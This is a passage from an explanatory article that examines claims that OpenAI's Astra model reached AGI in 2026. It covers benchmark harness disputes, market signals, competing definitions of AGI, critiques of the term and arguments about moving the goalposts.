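The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had declared an AGI era because Astra scored 99.9 per cent, when the model scored only 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's own harness. The difference is real, but the headline exaggerates the harness's role, because the harness that produced the higher score only let Astra keep its own earlier reasoning.

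### What investors did

Investors' reaction to Huang's claim was unclear. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent on the next trading day, while those of CoreWeave, whose business depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 per cent.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, would be a better signal. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow more. Both effects push rates up. By Halperin's rule of thumb, one percentage point of extra growth adds about one point to real rates, so if investors believed the AI executives who talk of 10 per cent growth, real rates would be near 10 per cent. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but Astra's release added little. The economists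 Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major AI releases.

This is evidence about what investors expect AI to do to the economy, so it matters most for definitions of AGI based on work. It is weak evidence about generality, because bond prices might change very little even if a machine could learn any human skill, if it were expensive or companies took years to adopt it.

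### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which organizes the annual conferences on AGI, published its review a week after Astra's release. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra with many of the tests researchers have proposed.

The proposed tests range from the Turing test and Nilsson's employment test to the Wozniak coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the review relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Other proposed tests had no direct results for Astra. OpenAI's own figures for Astra were uneven, with 97.6 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics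 problems, 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work.

The review also warned against crediting one system with another's results. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the review came out. Even a correct proof wouldn't show that the model on sale could have found it.

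The main definitions in the earlier sections lead to very different conclusions about whether the leading systems of late 2026 count as AGI, and most of these definitions have no complete test.

| Definition | Are the leading systems AGI? | Tests of these systems |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, and so were the chatbots of 2023 | No single test |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No single test; they rely on existing results |
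| OpenAI's charter | Probably not yet | Partial: the best result on the Remote Labor Index is 41.3% |
| Morris and colleagues | At least Emerging AGI; a higher level is possible | No full rating |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Unknown | No official score since GPT-5's 57% |
| Burnell and colleagues | No yes-or-no answer, only a profile | Not run |
| Legg and Hutter | No yes-or-no answer, only a score | Not run, and no one can calculate it exactly |
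| Wang | No yes-or-no answer, only a degree | Not run |
| ARC Prize | Not established | Partial: up to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but most human skills remain untested |

Brockman and Marcus could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

### Whether the word does more harm than good

Critics had attacked the term well before Astra. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the people trying to build it, and that the word helps technology companies raise billions while avoiding accountability. The term implies that a program good at predicting words can also repair social services or stop climate change. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said that people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve the climate problem. A government that believed him might delay cutting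 emissions while waiting for a technology that has no agreed definition.

Hanna and Bender also link the promise of AGI to public policy, including the Stargate plan to build AI data centres and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They suggest asking anyone who talks about AGI which social problems that person wants to cover up.

Companies' definitions tend to fit their businesses. Fletcher and Khan compare OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" with Google's "most cognitive tasks", and argue that each company's wording affects what outsiders measure and which problems the company can postpone. But someone can use a word to raise money and still be right about the technology. Hanna and Bender's description of chatbots as good at one thing is also outdated, since systems that began as word predictors have gone on to prove hundreds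 of theorems and learn unfamiliar games. Their point about conflicts of interest doesn't depend on that description, and Huang's post is a good example of such a conflict.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement, encourages bad science and lets researchers put off deciding what they want a general system to do. They recommended more specific and varied goals, with a larger role for other disciplines and communities in choosing them. Under this proposal, researchers might aim to detect a particular cancer earlier or to build a robot that can help an elderly person dress, and they could tell whether they had succeeded.

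The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies by comparing work on AGI to driving towards a region whose borders are vague only close up. A driver leaving London for the Scottish Highlands can choose a road, estimate the journey time and pack warm clothes without knowing exactly where the Highlands begin, because any sensible border is hundreds of miles to the north. Similarly, researchers in 2005 could agree that a chess program was far from AGI and that a machine able to learn many different jobs would be much closer.

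The comparison shows why a vague word can be useful for planning and when its vagueness becomes a problem. If a contract promised the driver a bonus on entering the Highlands, the border would matter near the end of the journey. By 2026 some definitions counted the leading systems as AGI and others didn't, so people who made promises about AGI needed to say which definition they meant.

The comparison also assumes that progress towards one definition is generally progress towards the others. This was mostly true when every system was narrow, because almost any gain in breadth was progress by every standard. It is less true now, because a company could move towards OpenAI's definition by training a model on thousands of common office tasks without making the model any quicker at learning a new one.

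A shared name can also hold a research community together. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase" to their colleagues. The name he later popularised helped such people find each other, and they didn't need an exact definition because nobody's payments depended on one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' objection is stronger now that AGI is the goal of some of the world's largest companies, which don't need a shared name to attract attention.

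### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard to get the answer it wants. Musser describes how the field kept redefining the boundary between people and machines to keep them apart after computers learned to play chess and Go and to hold a conversation; AI companies are now trying to remove it.

Some of the earlier changes were reasonable. People once thought that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so researchers looked for a better test of breadth. A change is harder to defend when it adds a requirement that was never part of the idea. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious. Gubrud's 1997 definition explicitly left consciousness out.

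Goertzel's verdict on Astra shows how easily the bar for AGI can rise. He told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But a machine that could do everything an experienced AI researcher can do would meet most definitions of AGI based on human ability. His first complaint is therefore a reason not to call Astra superhuman, and only the second bears on whether it is AGI.

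The research firm Forrester makes the charge against Marcus. He helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult. After Huang's post, Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. The AGI Society notes that Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

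Forrester is right that few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so the list is harder to satisfy than the definition. It is fair to criticise Marcus for having two standards and using the harder one. But he didn't invent that standard to exclude Astra, because he and Brundage published their bet at the end of 2024, before both the definition and Astra.

Forrester based its declaration that AGI had arrived on criteria it had published in August 2025, which is better practice than Huang's. Those criteria define AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. At the first of four stages, a system must carry out connected tasks over several days, notice gaps in its own knowledge, and improve its work using memory and self-criticism. But it only has to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision",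 which is an odd limit for something called general. Forrester itself says that Astra lost what it had learned during a game when the run ended, and that collaboration was its weakest point.

Huang's standard became looser in a different way, since he had a definite test in March but none in September. Brockman's phrase "most people's AGI threshold" is also much easier to satisfy than the standard in OpenAI's charter, because it depends on what people will call AGI. If companies use the word often enough, that threshold could fall without the machines improving.

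An outsider can judge these disputes by checking whether someone changed a test or a definition, and whether they did so before or after seeing the result. ARC Prize has replaced its tests twice as AI improved and plans more, but it still defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns. It says the tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. On that view, AGI arrives when nobody can find a skill that people learn more efficiently than AI does. This standard is very demanding, but anyone can test a claim to have met it by looking for such a skill.
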